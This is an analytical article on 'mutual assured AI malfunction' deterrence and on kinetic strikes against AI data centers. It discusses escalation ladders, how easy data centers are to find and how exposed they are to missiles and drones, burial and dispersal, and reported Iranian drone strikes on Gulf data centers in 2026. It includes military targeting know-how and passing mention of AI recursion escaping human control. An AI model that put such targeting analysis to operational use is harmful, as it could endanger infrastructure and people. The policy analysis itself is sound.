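# Military strikes on data centers in mutual assured AI malfunction

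## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and where do strikes on data centers stand in it?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states refrain from seeking AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, deals mainly with the United States and China. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side would ensure its own destruction by attacking. Most of the sabotage they describe is covert work by spies and hackers, but they also place kinetic strikes near the top of their list of options. These strikes would use physical force, such as missiles,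 bombs or armed drones, against the data centers where a rival builds its AI.

A frontier data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips, with the electricity supply and cooling that keep them running. AI developers first use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting, over weeks or months, the billions of numbers, known as weights, that determine how it behaves. They then use the same sort of chips to run the finished model, and having more chips lets more copies work at once. People in the field call this stock of chips, and the processing it supplies, compute. A thief can carry off a model's weights on a disk but can't carry off a hundred thousand chips and a power plant, so an attacker who wants to stop a project, and not merely steal from it, has reason to consider attacking the data center.

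### Why a rival's superintelligence would alarm a state

Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize the pace of weapons development more than any single superweapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than others could counter them. Nuclear weapons might not protect a state that fell behind. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave examples of AI capabilities that would weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, such as making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, locating mobile missile launchers, and designing a missile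 defense that works.

The United States and China seem to be only months apart in AI, and critics have asked how either could get so far ahead. Hendrycks's answer is the intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. In the podcast, he described a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, all working at 100 times human speed. At that rate, a lead of a few months might become one that nobody could close.

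The developer could also lose control during the recursion, since AI systems would be designing AI systems with very little human oversight. A rival government therefore has reason to worry either way. If the developer keeps control, it can use the resulting AI against others, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger, including its allies. The argument is clever because a government doesn't need to decide which danger is more likely. Officials can worry about misuse even if they think talk of runaway AI is nonsense, and about loss of control even if they completely trust the developer's intentions.

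Rival states would first have to take superintelligence seriously. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States developed superintelligence. His reasons for doubt include that many influential people in China are skeptical that today's language models will scale that far, and that disabling a nuclear arsenal whose command systems have no connection to outside networks might be hard even for an early superintelligence.

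### Denial, punishment and the case for MAIM

Deterrence means making an action less attractive by attaching harmful consequences to it, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, which requires the side making it to be able and willing to carry it out despite the harm to itself. The threatened harm must also outweigh what the other side hopes to gain.

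Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the action succeeds, such as economic sanctions on the invader. Wrecking a rival's AI project is denial, whereas threatening the rival's ports or banks until it gives up the project would be punishment.

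Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their case mostly on denial. They argue that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it, and that projects to build one are easy to spy on and sabotage. A state that sees one coming will therefore threaten to disable it, and will carry out the threat if it must. Every government can work this out in advance, so none can expect to finish a race and each has less reason to start one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarizes the paper for a general audience, suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and can begin without long treaty negotiations.

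The last step in the argument, from threat to restraint, is the weakest. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or races and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, it might as well race and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival bent on racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less money for research. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, especially the recursion, would push it toward safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, it would reveal its intentions. These effects are real, but they would slow a rival rather than deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences once it foresaw such a response.

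MIRI identifies the same gap by looking at what the winner stands to gain. If winning brings lasting dominance, a delay is a small setback by comparison, so an effective deterrent would also have to threaten punishment, which adds to the danger of escalation. MIRI concedes that leaders tend to dislike risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment could deter them even if the expected gains outweighed the expected losses.

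Delaney splits the argument into three premises and gives each a probability: China expects disempowerment (70%); given that, it takes maiming actions, his term for any such sabotage (60%); and given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied, these give roughly 25%. Cyberattacks alone could satisfy the second premise, so this is not the probability of a missile strike. Delaney also counts that premise as true only if attacks delay American AI by at least six months. On a strict reading, the estimate therefore excludes a threat that works without any attack, which is the result the proposal's supporters most want.

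### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term maiming attack for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, and they arrange the options on an escalation ladder, a ranked list of hostile steps from mild to severe. Their example has five rungs, with a named threshold between each rung and the next. From the bottom:

1. Espionage. Agents read a developer's workplace messages, get into employees' devices or gain access to its facilities. Nothing breaks.
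2. Covert sabotage. Attackers steal model weights, secretly degrade the training runs of destabilizing projects, or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even on a good day, so the developer may put the damage down to bad luck. The authors compare this rung to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges.
3. Overt sabotage. Attackers delete code or launch cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and the victim knows that it is under attack.
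4. Kinetic attack on data centers or the corresponding power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: large-scale attack on many data centers, and threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

A strike on a data center is thus the highest rung of the escalation ladder at which the attacker still targets a particular AI project. One rung higher, the attacker threatens more targets, including some that have no part in the dispute. Many data centers only run consumer services, and "Superintelligence Strategy" calls for states to be able to distinguish these from destabilizing projects. The purpose of the threat also changes at that rung, since MIRI observes that threatening non-AI assets is punishment rather than denial.

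The paper's ladder is only an example, and other people would build it differently. Delaney's ranking adds steps between cyberattacks and missile strikes, including physical sabotage that nobody can trace to a government and the assassination of leading researchers. It also continues above conventional missile strikes, to nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear detonations that would burn out electronics across a continent. A conventional strike on a data center is about midway up his list.

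*Superintelligence Strategy* does not recommend the fourth rung, kinetic attacks. It says that "some leaders may contemplate" them if lesser measures falter, but in the same sentence calls them "likely unnecessary". In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks went further and called a kinetic strike extremely escalatory and "pretty needless". He and his coauthors want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that nobody has to use missiles. They also want large data centers in remote places, as Cold War planners kept missile silos away from cities, so that an attack on one, or on the power plant beside it, would not endanger a nearby population.

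Kinetic strikes remain on the escalation ladder because the milder forms of sabotage below them may fail. A developer that tracks its model's performance closely can notice tampering and return to an earlier saved version, so that weeks of sabotage cause only a modest setback. Malware that ruins hardware rarely reaches all of it. By MIRI's account, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and operators who spot such an attack can cut the power. A kinetic strike destroys the chips or their electricity supply, and the attacker doesn't need access to the network. MIRI doubts that a strike would be decisive either, because conventional weapons also have trouble covering enough of a rival's compute. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

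The fourth rung also makes the first three more credible. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the early steps partly as messages, by which a state shows growing alarm and a readiness to go further. These messages carry little weight if the state has no stronger step to take. A government that had vetted its staff and sealed off its computers could withstand spies and hackers indefinitely. To withstand missiles, it would have to harden its sites, which means building or altering them to survive attack, and Hendrycks and Khoja regard that as ruinously slow and expensive. But an open attack on another power's territory is also the threat a government would find hardest to carry out. *Superintelligence Strategy* says little about that difficulty, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible AI regimes, lists it among the main open questions and describes destroying data centers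 as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney distinguishes two claims that are both called MAIM. Descriptive MAIM is the forecast that threats or acts of sabotage will keep any state from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the recommendation that people try to bring about and stabilize a situation in which the powers advance slowly together under that continuing threat, because this is the safest likely path. A reader can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone who expects sabotage but fears where it would lead would want to make sabotage harder.

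Hendrycks and his co-authors have been inconsistent about whether MAIM already exists or is a forecast. A heading in the paper calls MAIM "the default regime", as though it already held. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME op-ed that presented the paper to the public the same week, says MAIM "will become the default regime" once nations wake up to the possibility. In the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be later, not how China thinks now. The forecast is easier to defend. Governments certainly spy on each other's AI companies, but that does not yet amount to a shared understanding that each side will wreck the other's project. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

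Under the recommendation, states should also make the ladder common knowledge, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should agree not to harden their largest data centers, and they should accept inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to the rules. They should keep advanced chips away from groups that threats would not restrain. Hendrycks and Khoja describe these steps as a way to make unstructured preemption, which they expect in any case, steadier. This implies that the default would not be very safe, and a government that read only the forecast might reasonably conclude that it should start moving its data centers underground.

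### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hendrycks has said that he chose the acronym MAIM largely as an allusion to mutual assured destruction (MAD), and that the two differ in many ways. The differences are large enough to change what a reader should infer from the history of nuclear deterrence.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's approach to superintelligence |
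| Timing | Retaliation, after the attack | Preemption, before the project succeeds |
| What the response destroys | Cities and much of their population | A training run, code, chips or power supply |
| Whether the victim can rebuild | Not on any timescale that would comfort a government | Yes, given time, money and new chips |
| What must stay exposed | Each side's population | Each side's AI projects |
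| What must survive a first blow | Enough weapons to retaliate | Nothing in particular |
| How long it should last | No planned end | Some years, until states can verify each other's conduct |

The two middle rows matter most. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is far from certain, because even a small chance of losing every major city is intolerable. If the worst outcome under MAIM is a wrecked data center that a rich country can replace, the chance of losing it must be high to outweigh the hope of permanent dominance. MAIM therefore depends on the malfunction being "assured", which is the hardest part of its name to justify.

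The difference in timing both helps and hurts MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks two supports of the nuclear standoff, reliable retaliation and clear knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it needs neither, because it relies on preemption rather than retaliation, and a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could identify the saboteur. That seems right, but preemption requires someone to judge that a rival's research has become intolerable before it has done any harm, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear program, which is a closer fit than the Cold War.

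The parallel with nuclear deterrence holds up well on defenses. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles, on the reasoning that a side that felt safe might be tempted to strike. The argument against fortifying data centers follows the same logic. "Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM as a further vulnerability shared by states that can already destroy each other, so a state that struck a great power's data centers would be within reach of that power's nuclear weapons.

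### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Two years before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly proposed airstrikes on data centers as a way to enforce an international agreement on AI. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, made the proposal in a TIME op-ed on March 29, 2023. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, along with a falling limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model and a record of every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

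Both proposals can end in an attack on a data center, but they have little else in common. In MAIM, each rival threatens the other to preserve a balance of power, while ordinary AI development continues. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition to enforce a ban that bound its own members first. He told readers to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests, because he believed a superintelligence built by anyone under present conditions would kill everyone. His trigger, the construction of a large cluster, also comes much earlier than that of Hendrycks and his coauthors, who wait for something like an intelligence recursion. His op-ed has no escalation ladder in which covert sabotage precedes an airstrike. The airstrike instead enforces a rule the offender already knew about.

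Many readers thought Yudkowsky was calling for nuclear strikes. In a note added two days later, he denied it and said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He did accept that the coalition should carry out a conventional strike even if the target were a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He wanted this announced well in advance, because governments that are vague about what they will fight over can stumble into war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also argues for making such threats clear in advance.

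People immediately disagreed about whether such a strike would count as enforcing a treaty. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing it. Another replied that a state flagrantly disregarding the Biological Weapons Convention might also face force, whether or not it had signed, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. Yudkowsky conceded to critics that most agreements bind only their signatories and that a declared intention to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, Iraq's unfinished nuclear reactor, as a precedent.

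## How exposed are large AI data centers, and can they be protected?

Yudkowsky's airstrike and the fourth rung of the MAIM ladder both require an attacker to find a large data center and hit it. Large data centers are easy to find, but whether a weapon can reach one depends on who is attacking and where the data center is. The United States and China are in quite different positions, which complicates a theory that relies on mutual vulnerability.

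### What a gigawatt-scale site consists of

The industry measures data centers by electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI ranks the largest sites by IT power, the capacity for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%.

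Most of the floor space in a large AI data center holds racks, which are tall cabinets full of chips. One AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the site needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Power usually comes from the grid through a substation, with diesel generators as backup, but some developers are adding their own power plants. At least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, will have natural gas plants, mainly to avoid the long wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

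Large AI data centers are very hard to hide. Epoch AI, a small nonprofit, finds them using commercial satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and news reports, as its *Methodology* describes. Even free, low-resolution satellite images show land being cleared, long before a building has a roof. While looking for one of Meta's sites in an Ohio business park, Epoch AI's researchers happened to find two more, belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. An intelligence agency can do the same. Satellite images have limits, though. Data centers below about 100 megawatts are easy to miss, some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and a photograph doesn't show whose model is running on the chips.

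Keeping a site's location secret doesn't help for long either. The builders of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, had not disclosed its exact location, but in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the project, with a map that purported to show where it was (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

A gigawatt data center is also difficult to shield. Builders can thicken the walls and roof, but they can't seal the site off, because it has to take in a gigawatt of power and release the same amount of heat. The area to protect can also be very large. The original plan for the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE, covered 10 square miles.

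### How much compute the largest sites hold

Epoch AI expresses computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. These are the five largest sites by power in the latest figures from Epoch AI, all of them in the United States:

| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
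| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

About one in five of these estimates will be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The estimates also go out of date quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

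The five sites have 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks, or 28%. Those 99 hold about 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the five sites about an eighth of the world total, a rough estimate because one figure measures power and the other compute. Their share of American compute must be higher, but it is probably not much above 28%, because most of the tracked sites are American and counting the untracked ones would only lower the share. Destroying all five would therefore leave most American compute intact, but it would badly hurt the companies whose models were training there.

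According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten. Microsoft plans to reach about 2,263 megawatts at a Wisconsin site in 2028. Smaller sites are multiplying too, so computing capacity isn't necessarily becoming more concentrated.

China's known sites are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), or about a twentieth of Colossus 2. Alibaba's Zhangbei site has around 130,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, and that these made up about a third of the country's compute. That implies a national total near two million, less than one and a half times what Colossus 2 holds today.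 Horinger would then have about 4% of China's compute and Zhangbei about 7%. China has far less compute than the United States, but no known Chinese site holds a large share of the country's total. A bigger site may exist, since Epoch AI's coverage of China is thin.

### Whose weapons can reach whose data centers

Iran can reach data centers across the Persian Gulf with missiles and drones, and it damaged several in 2026. American bombers, ships and submarines carry conventional missiles that can reach much of China, although they would have to get past dense air defenses. Russia's bombers and submarines carry conventional cruise missiles with enough range to threaten North America.

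China's ability to do the same to American data centers is doubtful. China built most of its conventional missile force for a war around Taiwan, and the DF-26, the longest-range missile it has in large numbers, reaches about as far as Guam. The US Defense Department credits a newer missile, the DF-27, with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers, enough to reach Alaska, Hawaii and perhaps the northwestern corner of the mainland. The largest clusters of American sites in Epoch AI's data are in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa, all farther away. In 2023 the department reported that China might be exploring conventionally armed missiles of intercontinental range, which could reach these sites, but an American radar operator could not tell whether such a missile carried a nuclear warhead. Chinese submarines could bring shorter-range missiles closer if they crossed the Pacific undetected,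 but the missiles would still have to fly far inland.

For MAIM, this means that the United States could threaten a Chinese project with conventional missiles, but China might be unable to do the same and have to respond with cyberattacks, saboteurs or threats against targets closer to China. Hendrycks and his coauthors don't discuss this asymmetry. It weakens their argument less than it might, because they expect states to rely mainly on cyberattacks. But an American official whose project was protected from hackers would have less to fear from further escalation than a Chinese official in the same position.

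The Modern War Institute article argues that sites inside a country as large as the United States or China are safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, disagrees, saying that no data center can "assume sanctuary based on distance alone". The best evidence for this second view is Ukraine's June 2025 operation, in which its agents smuggled drones deep into Russia and hit bombers thousands of kilometers from the front. Distance still gives a lot of protection against missiles, but much less against an attacker who can get people and equipment into the country.

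American companies are also building data centers abroad, closer to potential attackers. Sites in the Gulf are within Iran's range, and sites in Southeast Asia are within China's. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee the physical safety of the chips.

### What air defense can and cannot do

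Air defense is layered: large interceptor missiles target ballistic missiles, smaller missiles and guns target cruise missiles and drones, and jammers cut a drone's radio link or confuse its navigation. Each battery covers a limited area and carries a limited number of shots. One advantage in defending a data center is that it never moves, so the defender knows exactly where to put the battery. In Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, the analyst Jesse Marks compares data centers to oil refineries and desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended and which are no less vulnerable to ballistic missiles. Marks thinks the important question is whether governments will extend the same protection to data centers or treat them as commercial real estate and leave them outside it.

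Air defense is difficult because a long-range attack drone can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs several million. Cheaper interceptors and jammers narrow the gap, but an attacker who can keep sending drones for weeks may still outlast the defense. Brookings concludes that hardening and air defense might not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones or keep the supporting power infrastructure running. In March 2026, drones damaged three Amazon data centers in a region with many American-made air defenses. This is weak evidence about how well a dedicated battery could protect a data center, since the defenders presumably prioritized military bases and cities.

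*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles, but cites no source for this. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. "Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. Many ordinary ballistic missiles fly that fast, and defenders do shoot them down. In May 2023, a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had promoted as an unstoppable hypersonic weapon.

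Glide vehicles are harder to stop. A rocket releases the vehicle at great speed, and it then steers through the upper atmosphere. It flies too low for some radars and interceptors, and defenders can't predict its path far ahead. The United States and Japan are developing an interceptor for that part of the flight, but it is still years from service. A defender can try to hit the vehicle as it dives in its last seconds, but would have very little warning.

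A weaker version of the claim, that no defender can promise to stop every incoming weapon, holds up well and applies to more than hypersonic weapons. If a battery has an 80% chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all of ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. One missile getting through might not disable a large campus, but a developer who needs years of uninterrupted work could not plan on those odds. Against China, however, an American developer might not need to rely on interceptors if China has no conventional hypersonic missile that can reach places like Ohio.

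### The case against burial

A developer that can't stop missiles might put the data center underground. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that this would be ruinous. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as a standard build, adding several years, and that total spending would rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is much harder than cooling a small bunker. If the developer later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be close to impossible. Insiders and hackers could still compromise the project, saboteurs could attack it during the long construction, and rivals could threaten assets unrelated to AI.

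The time and cost figures come without a breakdown. Surface sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). At three to five times the usual construction time, a project that would take two years on the surface would take six to ten underground. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas, gave Jones a much lower estimate: a little over three years, compared with one and a half to three for a surface site, at about twice the construction cost. Hall has a commercial interest in bunkers, and most of his clients want something smaller than a city block. Nobody appears to have buried anything close to a gigawatt of AI chips, so both estimates are extrapolations.

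"Several hundreds of billions" of dollars is a reasonable price for a very large buried data center, but most of the money would go on its size and its chips rather than on the digging. Epoch AI's cost model gives about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for a surface site, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. If burial doubled the $12 billion, as Hall's figure suggests, a gigawatt would cost $50 billion. If it multiplied the $12 billion by five, a gigawatt would cost $86 billion. For a single gigawatt to reach $300 billion, construction would have to cost more than 20 times as much as it does on the surface. A five-gigawatt site would cost about $190 billion on the surface, and $250 billion with the construction cost doubled.

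Delay is the better argument against burying a data center. At the current rate, the record for computing capacity at one site grows almost elevenfold in two years, so a developer who froze a design and opened two years late would have a
data center that was small by the standards of opening day. The point about expansion follows from the same trend, since the industry now takes about two years to grow tenfold. That point is slightly overstated, because each generation of chips does more work per watt and the owner of a buried site could install new chips without more excavation, although a tenfold gain would take a long time this way.

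Even with plenty of money and time, burying a data center can't fully protect it, because its heat still has to reach the surface and most projects will also draw their power from there. An attacker could therefore interrupt a buried project without reaching the chips. But burial would protect the hardware, which is about two-thirds of the cost, so the attack would cause an outage rather than destroy the data center. That difference matters to a government that wants to stop a rival's project for years.

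After Iran's attacks, UAE officials began revising the plan for the five-gigawatt campus, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on six unnamed sources. The project will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They are also adding interceptors and jamming equipment to the design, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned. People familiar with the project also said in The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that work had continued.

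This shows that a government will consider burial once somebody has fired at its data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors were writing about one enormous supercomputer deep underground, so it doesn't refute them. The Emiratis are considering smaller facilities, much closer to those already built in old mines and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule, so the project can't yet settle which estimate is right, a factor of five or a few extra months.

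### Splitting a project across several sites

The Emirati plan relies on dispersal at least as much as on concrete. Whether dispersal works for AI depends on how far apart chips can be while still training one model.

In a typical large training run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different batches of data. Each group calculates how the model's weights should change, then the groups average their results and apply the same change to every copy. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Very fast cables carry the traffic inside one building, but it becomes a bottleneck between cities. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of changes per cycle, which take 16 seconds to send over a link that carries a trillion bits per second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips will sit idle for much of the time.

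Engineers can reduce this delay in two main ways. They can lay more fiber between campuses, compress the data and send it while the chips are busy with the next calculation. Or they can synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site updates its own copy of the model hundreds of times before the sites synchronize. In the example above, synchronizing every 500 cycles would cut the average wait from 16 seconds to about 0.03. But the copies diverge between synchronizations, which can waste some of the work. Most public demonstrations have also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

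The fiber approach is already in commercial use. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to work together on training. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, with Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as leading examples. For China, Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl sells data center services, and the network's existence doesn't prove that anyone has trained a leading model across it. There is good public evidence for training across a few well-connected campuses, but the evidence for training across dozens of scattered ones is poor.

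Training is only part of AI development. The intelligence recursion that worries Hendrycks and his coauthors would consist largely of AI systems running experiments and writing code, and separate copies of a finished model can do that at different sites with modest links between them. Brookings reports that running finished models seems to take a growing share of compute, although analysts disagree about the trend. If that continues, intelligence recursion, the most alarming kind of project, may be one of the easier kinds to spread across many sites.

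Companies are already spreading their computing across sites for commercial reasons, since they rent capacity wherever they can get it. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of at least six large sites, which belong to three owners. To remove half the total capacity of the 99 data centers Epoch AI tracks, an attacker would have to destroy at least 11 sites, and in practice more, because sites are much smaller after the largest few. A developer who split a five-gigawatt project into 50 equal sites would present 50 targets, each about the smallest size that Epoch AI can spot without difficulty.

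Dispersing an AI project across many data centers also makes a strike politically harder. Attacking one or two sites would accomplish little, and attacking many, which is the fifth rung of the escalation ladder, would look like starting a war. The rival is left without an effective option on the fourth rung. But dispersal also makes the project harder to defend, because 50 sites need 50 sets of guards and far more interceptors than anyone is likely to buy for them.

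### Remote sites, and agreements not to harden

Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to keep data centers exposed by building them far from cities and agreeing not to harden them. Developers already plan to build 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to the Modern War Institute article. Remote sites suit training because no user is waiting for a response, whereas chatbots and other services respond faster when they run near their users. If developers ran training and consumer services at separate sites, a rival could more easily attack the first without disrupting the second. But the largest site is in Memphis, and Stargate UAE is being built near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has attacked.

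A strike on a remote data center would kill few bystanders, which makes it easier to order. Supporters of MAIM see this as part of the appeal, since a threat to launch a strike that would kill thousands of civilians is hard to believe. Those who think any attack on a nuclear power's territory could escalate into war would worry that this makes the first step easier to take.

The proposed agreement not to harden data centers is meant to address rumors of hardening as much as hardening itself. A government that merely suspected a rival of building underground could become convinced that the rival planned to race to superintelligence while protected from attack.

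Most people who write about protecting data centers give the opposite advice. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends that governments spread data centers out geographically, treat them as critical infrastructure and stop regarding their security as purely a matter of hacking. Another War on the Rocks article argues that present defenses leave data centers exposed and calls for hardening them. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that changes to harden critical infrastructure were "vitally necessary". These writers are concerned about Iran, Russia and terrorists. They fear that poorly defended data centers invite attack from anyone with a stock of drones, and that an enemy who can shut down a country's banks and payment systems can extort concessions from it.

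Each side has identified a real danger in the other's policy. Leaving data centers vulnerable to Chinese or American missiles, for the sake of stability between the two countries, would also leave them vulnerable to everyone else. But fortifying them against everyone would remove the threat of attack that is supposed to deter a country from pursuing a dangerous project.

A compromise would allow defenses against drones and truck bombs but forbid those that could withstand an attack by a major power. The two are hard to tell apart. Data centers already have blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers, and backup power. An interceptor battery that Abu Dhabi buys because of Iran would also work against other countries' missiles. Dispersal is even harder to prohibit, because a company that rents space at six sites may only be looking for available electricity. Deep excavation is the easiest to define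 and to see from above, so an agreement could probably cover it. Excavation would also take years, and a government that saw a rival start digging would know that its best chance to strike was before the rival finished.

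## What happened when data centers were struck in the 2026 Iran war?

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired drones and missiles at neighboring states, including some that host American bases, and within a day it had hit data centers in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing and storage. Most commentators call these the first deliberate strikes on commercial data centers in any war. The nearest precedent is from 2022, when Russia aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data center, according to Microsoft.

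### The strikes, from March to July

On March 1, Iran hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136s, cheap propeller-driven drones that explode on impact, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was down by the next day. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure, and took nearly 36 hours to identify them as drones, The Stack noted. It then said that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites and that a drone landing nearby had damaged the one in Bahrain. Some news reports count all three as direct hits, but Amazon was better placed to know. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target, Brookings reports. Klonowska and Schmitt couldn't tell whether Iran had aimed at it and narrowly missed or had aimed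 at something else.

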